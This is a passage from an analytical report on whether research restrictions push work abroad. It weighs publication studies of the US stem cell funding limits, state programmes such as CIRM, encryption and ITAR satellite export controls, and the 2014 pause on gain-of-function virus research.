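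The timing makes it plausible that the money had an effect, since grants from 2006 would start to produce papers in 2007 or soon after. The recovery in the two later states especially supports this, because a general boom in the first five would not explain it, but this evidence comes from only two states.

The main weakness of the comparison is that states did not adopt these programmes at random. California and Massachusetts already had some of the strongest biology departments and biotechnology industries in the country, and might have pulled ahead without state grants. One could test this by checking whether the same states also gained in RNA interference research, but Vakili and colleagues compared states only on human embryonic stem cell research.

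The fall in the other states is also ambiguous. Some scientists there may have given up the work for lack of money, while others may have moved to California with their projects. Each project that moved widens the gap between the two groups without adding to the national total, which is the bias Butts describes. So the comparison is reasonable evidence that state money changed where Americans did this research, but much weaker evidence about how much more of it they did.

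The shortfall that Furman and colleagues found came mostly in 2001 to 2003, before any of these state programmes existed. If they are right, the recovery must have begun with something other than state money, perhaps private donations or the first federal grants that NIH approved for the older lines, in February 2002.

### Federal policy in 2026

On 23 January 2026, NIH again restricted its funding of new lines when it stopped reviewing and approving additions to its registry while it considers whether newer methods could replace human embryonic stem cells (NIH, 2026). Scientists can still use federal money to study the 503 lines already approved, more than 200 of which carry disease-associated mutations. A line made now is in much the same position as one made the day after Bush's speech, in that it is legal but federal grants cannot support research on it.

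The practical effect is probably much smaller than in 2001, because scientists have 503 approved lines instead of 21. NIH also pointed out that laboratories had been submitting fewer lines and that it had last approved one in December 2023. NIH's spending on embryonic cells had been roughly flat since 2019, while spending on induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming adult cells, was rising.

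Officials defended the pause mainly on scientific grounds. In NIH's announcement, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spoke of moving beyond "practices becoming obsolete". Moral objections may also have contributed. A day earlier, the administration had ended NIH funding for research using fetal tissue from abortions, a step that anti-abortion groups had long wanted, according to The Independent's *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research*.

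NIH took public comments until 24 April. Randolph (2026) reports in *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* that FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, asked NIH to lift the pause. In August, NIH's *Stem Cell and Developmental Biology Policy* still described the pause as in force.

### California's programme in 2026

CIRM has outlasted the federal policy that prompted it. In 2020, eleven years after the repeal, California's voters gave it another $5.5 billion, which brought the total to $8.5 billion. In June 2026 CIRM approved a research budget of $662 million for the coming year, its largest ever. It has supported more than 100 clinical trials and now funds gene therapy as well as stem cell research, including a new programme for rare diseases.

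Its priorities are still changing. Jensen (2026), in *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency*, reports that in September the board rejected a $12 million trial of a treatment in the womb for Fanconi anaemia, a rare inherited disease. Scientific reviewers had given the proposal, from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, 90 points out of 100. CIRM's staff said that scientific merit alone was not necessarily enough reason to fund a trial. (The larger sum in Jensen's title presumably includes interest on the state's bonds.)

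Some patients think the programme has been too slow. Morrison (2026), who has the nerve disease ALS, complains in *Medical breakthroughs shouldn't take decades* that its first therapy, for children with a rare immune disorder, arrived only in 2026, 22 years after the vote. He wants the state to attach deadlines to its funding. His complaint is understandable, but new kinds of treatment often take decades to develop, so the delay does not show that federal funding would have been faster.

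In November 2026 Californians approved Proposition 38, a separate measure that allows the state to borrow $8.4 billion for research on the immune system. CBS News' *California voters pass Prop. 38, authorizing state bonds for immunology medical research* reports that the vote came while the Trump administration was cutting billions of dollars from medical research. Half of the money will go to a single institute affiliated with the University of California. Opponents argued that the criteria for choosing it fit only one candidate, whose founder had given more than $40 million to the campaign.

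## Did the United States lose stem cell research to other countries?

The United States probably lost some stem cell research to other countries, mostly in the first few years of the 2001 policy. It published more work on human embryonic stem cells than any other country throughout the policy. But from 2001 to 2003 it produced much less than its record in a similar field would suggest, and by 2007 it had closed much of that gap. It is far less certain how much of the missing work other countries took over, because the best data are compatible with anything from almost none of it to all of it.

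### The falling American share

Much of the worry about American decline came from a short letter to *Nature Biotechnology*. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research*, searched for papers published between November 1998 and the end of 2004 and found 1,392, of which only 132 used or derived human embryonic stem cells. They sorted these 132 by whether they came from American institutions, foreign institutions or international teams. From 2002, the foreign papers clearly outnumbered the American ones.

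News reports summarised this as a fall in the American share from a third in 2002 to a quarter in 2004, but the number of papers was small. *Stem Cell Spin* (2006), a reply in The New Atlantis, a journal that supported the Bush policy, reports that Americans published 3 of 10 papers in 2002 and 20 of 77 in 2004. If three more of those 77 papers had been American, the share would have stayed at about 30%.

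The letter also counted international papers separately, so a paper by a Harvard group and an Israeli group did not count as American. In one comparison of 108 papers from 2002 to 2004, 32 were purely American, 53 purely foreign and 23 international, so Americans may have contributed to as many as half. Because Owen-Smith and McCormick had no other field for comparison, they could not separate the effect of the policy from the general spread of biology around the world.

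But they also found that American papers appeared in more influential journals on average and that American institutions kept entering the field. Of the 24 institutions that published their first paper on these cells in 2003, 11 were American, as were 21 of the 50 newcomers in 2004.

The New Atlantis objected that the letter compared the United States with the rest of the world combined, although no other single country came close to it. This is a fair point about who was leading, but it doesn't show that the policy was harmless, because a country can lead while doing less than it otherwise would. The reply also pointed out that American output had grown nearly sevenfold in two years. World output, however, had grown nearly eightfold. The reply also gave 46% as the American share of publications, when that was the American share of the institutions involved.

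### How useful were the approved lines?

The New Atlantis had a stronger case about the cell lines. Only 19 of the 132 papers used or derived any line that did not qualify for federal money, although critics had called the qualifying lines inadequate or even useless. Much of this research took place abroad, where scientists did not have to follow American funding rules.

*Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research* (Löser, Schirm and colleagues, 2010) examined 989 papers published by the end of 2008. Lines from WiCell, the Wisconsin institute that distributes Thomson's original cells, appeared in about 75% of the American papers, 74.5% of the British ones and 90% of the Canadian ones, although Britain and Canada allowed scientists to make new lines. Joint work with Americans explains little of the British and Canadian use, since only 11% of the British papers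 and 20% of the Canadian ones had American co-authors. Australian, Swedish and Korean groups worked almost entirely with other lines, mostly from suppliers in their own region.

The approved lines were clearly useful, but their wide use doesn't show that they were adequate. Laboratories have good reason to choose lines that are already well described, because their results will be comparable with earlier ones. A count of published papers also leaves out the experiments that Americans would have done on newer lines if they'd had the money.

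### Comparisons with other fields

Aaron Levine, a policy researcher, compared the American share of papers on human embryonic stem cells with the American share in five less controversial areas of biomedicine. His *Trends in the geographic distribution of human embryonic stem-cell research*, first published in 2005, found that the share was significantly lower for stem cells, and that it fell sharply in 2003 and stayed low in 2004.

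Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research*, then compared three sets of papers published up to 2006. The first contained 1,112 papers citing Thomson's 1998 article on isolating human embryonic stem cells. The second contained 1,951 papers citing the first article on RNA interference, a gene-silencing method that several of these studies use as a comparison. The third contained roughly 19,000 papers citing any of 50 highly cited articles on molecular biology and genetics from 1998. He assigned each paper to the country of its corresponding author, who is usually the head of the laboratory.

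Americans wrote 36% of the papers in the stem cell set, compared with 47% in the RNA interference set and 46% in the general set. All the source articles date from 1998, so a general decline in American science should have affected the three sets about equally. The gap of about ten percentage points is therefore decent evidence that something specific to stem cells held Americans back.

Levine didn't establish that the federal policy caused the publication gap. He suggested that some research might have moved to American companies, which have less reason to publish. If so, part of the gap was research that continued with different funding but wasn't published. His set of stem cell papers also included work in related fields that only cited Thomson, so it covered more research than the policy restricted.

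### The shortfall of 2001 to 2003

Furman and colleagues followed the change year by year. They started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a report that NIH had prepared for the administration in June 2001, and 51 on RNA interference, from a list compiled by a company that sold products for it. For each year from 1996 to 2007 they counted how often American and foreign scientists cited each paper. Their measure was, in effect,

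relative American output = (US ÷ foreign citations, stem cells) ÷ (US ÷ foreign citations, RNA interference),

adjusted for the age of each paper and for how often scientists cited it in general. A value of 1 means that Americans did as well in stem cells as in the comparison field, and 0.5 means that they did half as well.

The value was 0.89 in 2000. It fell to 0.49 in 2001 and to 0.40 in 2003, then rose to 0.67 in 2004. By 2007 it was 0.79, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from 1.

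The August 2001 rule can't explain a sharp fall in 2001, because Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. They attribute the fall to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when NIH stopped considering the applications it had invited under Clinton. This is plausible, but it means that the estimate combines the effect of the rule with the effect of not knowing what the rule would be. There was also a weaker dip in 1999, to 0.64, which Bush's policies couldn't have caused because he wasn't yet in office.

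The size of the shortfall depends on the comparison field. Furman and colleagues also compared the stem cell papers with neighboring papers in the same journals and with research on adult and animal stem cells.

| Comparison | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | 51% below | 59% below | 29% below |
| Neighbouring papers in the same journals | 37% below | 46% below | 23% below |
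| Adult and animal stem cells | 28% below (not significant) | 36% below | 5% above (not significant) |

All three comparisons show a large shortfall in 2002 and 2003, followed by a recovery, so the early shortfall is one of the more secure findings in the literature. It is much less clear whether a shortfall remained after 2004.

Stem cell research recovered faster at leading American universities than at other American institutions. At the top 25 universities, output averaged about 33% below the expected level but almost fully recovered after 2003. Output at other institutions was about 46% below the expected level and had not caught up by 2007. Interviews with scientists suggested that the leading universities found it easier to raise private money, though even Harvard needed time. Its stem cell institute was distributing only about $1.8 million in research grants in 2005. A national total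 can therefore look healthy while researchers at less wealthy universities are still unable to do this work.

### Studies that found no loss

*Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) found no American decline when it counted only papers that reported experiments on the cells. Groups with an American corresponding author published 41.2% of these papers from 2002 to 2006 and 41.6% from 2007 to 2011. Scientists also cited American papers more often than foreign ones. The study was a reply to *The race is on* (DeRouen and colleagues, 2012), which had looked at similar papers and reported that American publication was slowing relative to other countries in 2008 to 2010.

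The steady share is good evidence against a growing American decline. It is much weaker evidence about whether the policy had an effect, because the first period starts in 2002, after the rule was in force. If the policy had lowered the American share from 50% to 41% in 2001 and kept it there, these figures would look the same.

Löser and colleagues also criticised the use of RNA interference as a comparison, because any competent molecular biology laboratory could adopt it, whereas human embryonic stem cells were scarce, hard to grow and required special training. The objection is serious because only a handful of laboratories had the necessary skills in 2001, and several of them were in Israel, Australia and Britain. Those countries might have done unusually well in the early years whatever the United States did. But Americans and foreigners had cited the two fields in similar proportions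 before 2001, and the shortfall also appears with the other two comparisons.

Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, divided 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 by subject. The American share of all the papers rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 31% in 2006–2008, while the American share of research on RNA interference fell from 47% to 34%. These figures are weak evidence that the policy helped, because there were so few stem cell papers before 2002 that the starting figure is very unreliable.

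They also found that the American share of papers on derivation, the making of new lines, fell from 25% before 2002 to 13.9% in 2002–2005, while the American share of research on how the cells develop into other types rose from 25% to 31.6%. Britain, China and South Korea all increased their shares of derivation papers. This fits the policy well, because a new line was much less valuable to an American laboratory that couldn't study it with federal money.

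The fall in the American share of derivation papers is also the clearest sign of a particular kind of work moving abroad, but only 94 of the 993 papers involved derivation. Judging by the percentages, Americans took part in about two derivation papers in the first period and five in the second, so the American number may well have risen while the share fell. Congress had also kept federal money out of derivation since 1996, so not all of the American weakness can be due to Bush.

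Vakili and colleagues studied the largest set, 1,847 papers from 1999 to 2010, and credited each joint paper to every country involved. The American share was 34%, the same as in RNA interference and higher than the 29% in other stem cell research. They concluded that after a short lag the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American work.

Their figures are reassuring about the decade as a whole but show little about its beginning. They found only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells from the first five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of their total. Even if American output had halved in those years, the American share for the decade would hardly have changed.

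### Why the results differ

| Study | What it counted | Comparison | Result for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen-Smith and McCormick | 132 papers using the cells, 1998–2004 | None | 26% of papers in 2004, excluding joint papers |
| Levine (2008) | 1,112 papers citing Thomson, to 2006 | RNA interference; general biology | 36%, against 47% and 46% |
| Furman and colleagues | Citations to 16 key papers, 1996–2007 | RNA interference | 59% below the expected level in 2002–2003, 29% in 2004–2007 |
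| Löser and colleagues (2012) | Papers using the cells, 2002–2011 | None for the early years | Steady at 41% to 42% |
| Moon and Cho | 993 papers, 1998–2008 | RNA interference | Overall share up, derivation share down at first |
| Vakili and colleagues | 1,847 papers, 1999–2010 | RNA interference; other stem cells | 34%, against 34% and 29% |

Estimates of the American share of papers depend heavily on how international papers are counted. For 2004, Owen-Smith and McCormick found 20 American papers out of 77, or 26%. Löser's group found 41 out of 98, or 42%, partly because it counted an international paper as American if the corresponding author worked in the United States.

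Studies that count citations to the original discoveries generally find an American shortfall, while most of those that count experiments on human embryonic stem cells do not. The citation counts include much research that did not use these cells. The policy may have discouraged Americans from entering the wider field around the discovery, while laboratories already growing the cells continued their work.

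Differences in the period studied probably explain most of the remaining disagreement. The field was very small in 2002 and more than ten times larger by 2011, so most of the papers in any total for the decade come from its later years. If the policy delayed American research by perhaps two or three years, that would fit both the early gap that Furman and colleagues found and Vakili's normal-looking total.

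### What leakage rate do the studies allow?

None of the studies reports a leakage rate, but the data from Furman and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Their main estimate is that American output from 2002 to 2007, relative to foreign output, was 41% lower than expected from the comparison field, RNA interference. That gap could reflect an American loss, a foreign gain, or both. The same regression estimates that research on these cells outside the United States rose by about 8% relative to research on RNA interference.

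Americans and foreigners produced similar numbers of papers before 2001, so suppose each group would have produced 100 without the policy. Foreign output rises to 108. American output is 41% lower than that, or about 64. The United States loses 36 papers and other countries gain 8, so the leakage rate is 8 out of 36, or about 22%.

This 8% figure is not very reliable. It was not statistically significant, and its 95% margin of error runs from a fall of 44% to a rise of 108%. At the bottom of the range, no work moved abroad and other countries lost research too. At the top, American output was above the expected level, so there was no loss to replace. RNA interference also grew explosively after 2000 for reasons unrelated to stem cells, which makes it a poor guide to how large the stem cell field should have become, though a better one to how the two fields should have been divided between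 countries.

The studies therefore provide much stronger evidence of a relative American shortfall in the early years than of any particular leakage rate. If Vakili and colleagues are right that there was no significant American loss over the decade as a whole, a leakage rate for that period has no useful meaning, because there was hardly any lost work to move.

### Britain, Israel, Singapore and the others

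Britain, Israel, Singapore, China and Australia produced significantly more stem cell research than Levine expected from their records in general biology. China also did unusually well in RNA interference, so its growing investment in science probably explains much of its success. The other four stood out only in stem cells. Israel's share of the stem cell papers was 6.5 times its share of the general biology papers, and for Singapore the ratio was 8.8.

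National shares add up to 100%, so an American shortfall raises other countries' shares even if they do no extra work. A fall in the American share from 46% to 36% would, alone, have raised every other country's share by less than a fifth. Singapore and Israel gained far more than this, while Japan and France fell behind, so something in the individual countries must also have mattered.

Policy was probably part of the reason. Britain, Israel, Singapore and China all allowed scientists to derive new stem cell lines from leftover embryos and by cloning, and supported the research with public money. Australia allowed the use of leftover embryos in 2002 and cloning at the end of 2006. Vakili and colleagues found a similar pattern across a larger group of countries. Those with restrictive policies, such as Germany, Italy and Japan, published 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but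 25% of those on RNA interference.

Scientists in Israel, Australia and Britain were already among the leaders before 2001, so the American rule did not necessarily cause these countries' gains. Joseph Itskovitz-Eldor, in Israel, had long collaborated with Thomson, and Australian researchers worked with Ariff Bongso in Singapore. Furman and colleagues note that few countries changed their policies radically in response to Bush, and that foreign funding was small even compared with the limited American funding. Much of the foreign work would therefore have happened anyway.

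Some evidence suggests that other countries responded directly to American reluctance. Dominique McMahon, whose doctoral research Vakili and colleagues cite, interviewed people in China, India and Brazil who saw it as an opportunity for their own countries. If governments and scientists invested more for this reason, that is leakage, but the interviews don't show how much money or research followed.

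South Korea is an example of how easily people at the time could overestimate foreign progress. In 2004 and 2005 Hwang Woo-suk's group alarmed many American scientists by claiming to have derived stem cells from cloned human embryos, including lines matched to individual patients. The work was fraudulent, and *Science* retracted both papers in January 2006. Korea's most famous lead over the United States had therefore never existed, although the country did publish a good deal of genuine research, about 6% of the world's papers by the end of 2008.

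### Did scientists move?

Individual scientists did move. The best-known was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California, San Francisco, for Cambridge in 2001. He announced the move a few weeks before Bush's speech, so he could have been responding to uncertainty about the policy, but not to the rule itself.

Foreign governments also tried to recruit stem cell researchers and companies. A *New York Times* report cited by Levine described Singapore in 2006 as luring leading stem cell researchers with money and freedom. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that criticised the Bush policy, wrote that Prime Minister Tony Blair hoped to attract private American stem cell companies to Britain. It added that Britain was building ties with California's stem cell institute, partly because scientists there could do more than those with only federal money.

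Recruitment campaigns and a few famous cases don't establish how many researchers left. The publication studies help little, because they record where an author worked when a paper appeared, not whether the author had moved. New American institutions steadily entered the field in 2003 and 2004, which is evidence against a mass departure. The United States could still have lost a few important researchers, and their loss might have had a disproportionate effect because only a handful of laboratories had the skills.

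### Collaboration instead of moving

An American researcher who wanted to work with newer lines could also find a foreign partner. The partner could do the restricted experiments abroad with foreign money, while the American laboratory did related work that its funders allowed. Even so, the ideas and some of the credit stayed in the United States.

Furman and colleagues provide the best evidence that this happened. The number of papers written only by Americans fell sharply after the policy. The number written by Americans with foreign coauthors fell in 2001 but then showed no further effect. Moon and Cho found that American collaboration with permissive countries was especially common in derivation, the work for which a foreign partner would have been most useful.

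Americans' choice of foreign partners is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they may simply have worked with foreign researchers in proportion to how many there were. Vakili and colleagues report that Americans working on human embryonic stem cells wrote papers with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with only 1.5 times in RNA interference and other stem cell research. They suggest that Americans may have collaborated to hedge against the restrictions at home. But the permissive countries also published almost five times as many papers on human embryonic stem cells as the restrictive countries did, and only about 1.5 times as many in the other two fields.

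International collaboration was also increasing anyway. In *Globalization of Stem Cell Science*, Luo and Matthews (2013) examined more than 2,800 papers on all kinds of stem cells in leading journals and found that the share involving international collaboration rose from 20.9% in 2000 to 36% in 2010. Estimates for American papers on human embryonic stem cells are not unusually high: 22% up to 2008 in Löser's data, and almost 30% for the decade in Vakili's. Collaboration probably softened the effect of the policy, but most of it would presumably have happened without the policy.

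### Adult and animal stem cells

Scientists could also stay where they were and switch to cells that the policy did not restrict. This kind of displacement is almost impossible to see in national totals. Vakili and colleagues counted 64,047 papers on other stem cells from 1999 to 2010, so if 300 projects on human embryonic cells had switched to mouse or adult cells, they would have added less than 0.5% to that count.

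The results from Furman and colleagues give an indirect test of whether American researchers switched from embryonic to other stem cells. If many had, American research on other stem cells should have grown, and the shortfall in embryonic research should have looked especially large in comparison. Instead, the shortfall was smaller when compared with other stem cell research than with RNA interference. American work on other stem cells seems to have fallen behind too, perhaps because the controversy made the whole area less attractive, or perhaps because Americans were unusually strong in RNA interference. Some researchers surely switched, but there is no sign that many did.

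### Did the limits hasten induced pluripotent stem cells?

In November 2007 two laboratories, Shinya Yamanaka's at Kyoto University and Thomson's in Wisconsin, reported that they had made induced pluripotent stem cells from ordinary human cells. Yamanaka's laboratory had done the same with mouse cells in 2006. The new cells behaved much like embryonic stem cells, but nobody had to destroy an embryo to make them, and American scientists could study them with federal money.

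The decisive discovery came from Japan, where the American rule did not apply, and this is the main reason to doubt that the American limits forced scientists to find a better method. Bush did order the government to support alternatives to embryonic cells, but only in June 2007, nearly a year after the mouse results and too late to have had much influence on the papers that appeared that November.

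Japan's own restrictions are a better candidate. Levine cites complaints that Japanese bureaucracy was delaying acceptable projects on embryonic stem cells, and Vakili and colleagues class Japan as a restrictive country, although Moon and Cho group it with the permissive ones. Yamanaka has also said he wanted to avoid destroying embryos, a view he could have held under any funding rule. There was also a good medical reason to pursue the method, because cells made from a patient's own body might avoid immune rejection.

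The American policy may have influenced Thomson's group more. But his laboratory was among the least constrained in the country, because its own stem cell lines qualified for federal funding and were the most widely used in the world. Its scientists had reasons to look for an alternative, including the public controversy, but it is hard to attribute their work to a shortage of approved cells.

The restrictions could even have slowed the discovery, because researchers needed embryonic stem cells to know what a successfully reprogrammed cell should look like. Löser and colleagues found that 14 of the 16 papers on human induced cells in 2008 also used human embryonic stem cells or material from them, as did 47 of the 66 in the first nine months of 2009. By 2012 they also suggested that people and facilities from embryonic research had helped the new field grow so quickly. If the restrictions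 reduced the number of people trained on embryonic cells, fewer people would have been ready to develop the substitute.

The method for making induced cells probably arose largely independently of the American limits. The limits may have encouraged Americans to adopt it, and groups with an American corresponding author published two thirds of the papers on human induced cells in 2008. But their share fell to just under half by 2011 as other countries caught up. Research on embryonic cells kept growing, reaching 430 papers in 2011. Its growth slowed slightly from 2009, the year Obama lifted the restriction, so scientists who switched to induced cells after that were probably drawn by the cells' advantages.

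## Why did the two cases differ, and how typical are they?

The two cases probably turned out differently mainly because the encryption rules left foreign customers without a product, while the stem cell policy left American scientists without federal money. Foreign companies could make money by selling to those customers, whereas the scientists mostly needed another funder, and many eventually found one in the United States. We can't tell from either case how much research usually moves, because people remember both for the work that did move. The evidence from four other restrictions is more mixed. For one of them, on virus research, there is hardly any evidence that work moved.

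### Feature by feature

| Feature | Encryption | Stem cells | Likely effect on leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule restricted | Sending products and code abroad | Federal money for research on newer cell lines | A sales ban favours foreign suppliers; a funding limit favours other funders, at home or abroad |
| Cost of doing the work elsewhere | Low for add-on tools, very high for a word processor or operating system | High: a laboratory, trained staff and often duplicate equipment | High costs lower it |
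| Copying the product | Free and perfect | Possible, but the recipient needed skill to keep the cells alive | Spreads the product, but may reduce the need for new work |
| Skill already abroad | Widespread | A handful of laboratories in a few countries | Raises it |
| Who welcomed the work | Paying customers | US states, donors, and governments such as Britain's and Singapore's | A welcome raises it |
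| Whether other countries joined | Partly, through a loose agreement | No, though some had their own limits | Each extra country lowers it |
| Whether people expected the rule to end | Unclear | Quite possibly, with a new president | A short rule encourages waiting instead of moving |

With seven features and only two cases, almost any feature could explain almost any difference in outcome. Comparisons within each case are more useful, because the rule stayed the same while some of the features varied.

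Who has a reason to respond to a rule depends on what it restricts. American cryptographers could keep working and selling at home, so few of them had to leave. But a German bank that wanted strong encryption for its customers had to find another supplier, and Brokat grew by serving such banks. The stem cell policy didn't leave foreign customers in need of a new supplier. An Israeli laboratory gained, at most, a head start over its American rivals and perhaps a few recruits. Both histories therefore fit the expectation in the table, although American stem cell output began to recover before any state programme existed.

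The best-supported explanation is how difficult it was to work elsewhere. Under the same export rules, a dozen programmers restored strong encryption to Netscape's browser within a day, but at least until 1996 very few foreign companies offered general-purpose software with encryption built in. Adding encryption was easier than replacing the software around it. Similarly, the leading American universities, which could raise private money more easily, recovered from the stem cell policy sooner than the rest.

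Copying a product abroad is easy to confuse with displacing research. Once PGP was on foreign computers, the export controls could not reverse its spread, but people abroad had not needed to invent it. Easy copying may reduce the amount of research that moves, since copying a product costs less than developing a rival. Stem cell lines were much harder to copy, yet laboratories abroad used Wisconsin's lines widely. A product that spreads easily is hard to restrict, but we can infer little from that about who will do the next piece of research.

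Leakage ought to be higher when researchers abroad already have the skills to take over the restricted work. In both cases, much of the foreign work took place where people had those skills, such as Switzerland for ciphers and Israel for stem cells. But researchers there would have done much of it without any American restriction, and only the extra work counts as leakage. A country with strong researchers can therefore appear to have benefited from a restriction when it gained very little.

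The record of the states that funded stem cell research suggests that a welcoming funder attracts work, though some of those states were already strong in biology. In encryption, customers attracted the work, and foreign governments with their own export controls were often unhelpful.

Neither case properly tests what happens when other countries join a restriction. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tightened their rules on mass-market encryption only about a year before the United States lifted most of its controls on it. In stem cell research, Germany, Italy and Japan had restrictive policies of their own, which probably reduced their output. If Britain and Israel had adopted similar limits, American scientists would have had fewer foreign partners to choose from, and more of the research would presumably never have been done.

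Expectations are the hardest feature to check because researchers rarely write them down. RSA opened its Brisbane centre a year before the export reform, so it either did not see the reform coming or thought the branch worth having anyway. Stem cell scientists knew that the next president might drop Bush's policy. Some may have waited, which would fit the view that the policy mainly delayed their work. But people may also leave a field because its future is uncertain, which may be why American output fell as early as 2001.

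### The problem with famous cases

People cite these two cases because they illustrate displacement, and this selection can make displacement seem much more common than it is. Suppose governments had restricted 100 fields of research, and most of the work moved in 20 of them and disappeared in 80. Suppose people remember half of the first group, because they can point to foreign companies and laboratories, but only one in twenty of the second. They will remember 10 cases where the work moved and 4 where it disappeared, so displacement will seem to happen 71% of the time, although the true figure is 20%. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the error is realistic.

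Interested parties make the problem worse because they have reason to publicise foreign work, while hardly anyone has a reason to pay for a survey of experiments that nobody did. An industry coalition helped pay for the 1999 survey of foreign encryption products, and universities and patient groups had good reason to publicise foreign progress on stem cells.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Governments are more likely to abandon a restriction if it is driving an industry abroad, so restrictions that last for decades will tend to be ones that caused little displacement or covered things few people wanted to do. Someone who studies only these long-lived restrictions will therefore overestimate how well restrictions work in general.

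The best remedy would be to list every restriction of a given kind before looking at the results. Nobody seems to have done this for research. The four restrictions below are also hand-picked, but they at least vary in the features that seem to matter.

### Satellites and "ITAR-free" parts

The United States has usually controlled commercial satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department rules that also covered most encryption until the end of 1996. Hoffner (2020) explains in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that satellites moved to the Commerce Department's more lenient list in 1996. Congress moved them back in 1998, after American companies allegedly helped China find out why two of its rockets had failed, and they remained under ITAR until 2014. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained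 no ITAR-controlled parts and could therefore fly on Chinese rockets.

The features suggest that displacement would be slow, because satellites are expensive and can't be copied over the internet, but substantial, because Europe already had the skill to build them, foreign customers had money, and European governments wanted their own space industries. Some business did move. According to The Space Review, after 1999 Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to the American rules and chose European ones.

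It is much harder to say how far the American industry declined. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) gives three different measures, and *Issue Number One* (2012) reports a trade association's figures, which show a far steeper fall.

| Source | What it counted | American share before | American share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 42% (2002–2006) |
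| Air Force Research Laboratory | Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 65% (2002–2006) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% (2002–2006) |
| The Space Review | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (since then) |
| Trade association, in Issue Number One | Satellite sales | 75% (1995) | 25% (2005) |

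The fall is smallest for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. According to the Air Force study, these are a better guide to competitiveness because they take so much money and technology to build. The study also attributes part of the high American share of all communications satellites in the earlier years to large networks of low-orbit satellites, mostly from American manufacturers.

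American revenue fell from an average of $6.6 billion a year in 1996–1998 to $4.2 billion in 2002–2006. The market shares imply that foreign revenue rose from about $3.9 billion to $5.8 billion. Foreign companies therefore gained about $1.9 billion a year while American ones lost $2.4 billion. If nothing else had changed, this would be a leakage rate of roughly 80%.

But other things had changed too. The telecommunications industry collapsed in 2001, and several American satellite companies went bankrupt or cancelled their plans. The satellite industry also records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the order, so many of the satellites in the "before" figures were ordered while ITAR still applied. The first ITAR-free satellite flew in April 2005, well after the American share had begun to fall. Hoffner also points out that the share reached 69%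 in 2013, when satellites were still under ITAR. It might have been even higher without the rules, but the recovery is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had permanently driven the industry abroad.

The ITAR-free satellites were also less independent than advertised. State Department investigators found that the most profitable model, the Spacebus 4000, had always contained controlled American parts, because some suppliers had not obtained the necessary licences. By 2013 its maker had given up the whole line. Even a large European company with a strong commercial incentive struggled to replace everything the Americans supplied.

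Smaller products may have been easier to replace. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* reports that European manufacturers were gradually designing American components out of their satellites and rocket motors. The best evidence on what companies did is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), a mandatory survey with 3,780 responses. Of these, 514 named at least one harm from export controls:

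- 128 said the controls had helped to create foreign competitors.
- 100 had changed their spending on research and development.
- 83 had abandoned or altered a line of business.
- 19 had moved production or research abroad.

The respondents had an interest in looser rules, yet even among organisations that complained, fewer than 4% said they had moved any facilities. Relocation, the usual image of displacement, was the rarest response. Some research stopped. One large company, for instance, ended a joint project with a British firm because ITAR would have covered the result. Among organisations that used the export system, 28% of universities had changed their research spending, compared with 9% of companies.

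### The pause on virus research

In 2012 two research groups published experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The experiments alarmed many scientists because the virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes two pauses in such research. The groups' leaders and 37 colleagues agreed to stop the work for 60 days, and this moratorium eventually lasted a year. In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the United States paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

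This is the closest parallel to the stem cell policy as a test of displacement. The government again withheld its own money and left privately funded research legal, although Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reports that it also asked scientists doing such experiments to stop voluntarily. The skills were widespread, too. *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that scientists published about 7,000 papers between 2000 and mid-2022 on experiments that strengthened or weakened a pathogen. Researchers at American institutions contributed to 53% of them, and those at Chinese institutions to 21%. About a fifth of the papers used serial passaging, in which scientists infect one set of cells or animals after another and let the pathogen evolve. The technique needs only basic laboratory equipment.

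The limited evidence mostly suggests delay, although skill and cost alone would lead one to expect a good deal of displacement. The pause affected 21 projects (Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*), and the head of NIH said that 10 of them later received exemptions (Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*). Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, who had led one of the ferret studies, apparently waited, since he said when the pause ended that his group would propose experiments it had been unable to do in the meantime (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). Some of the other work was unlikely to resume because it was out of date by then (Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research*).

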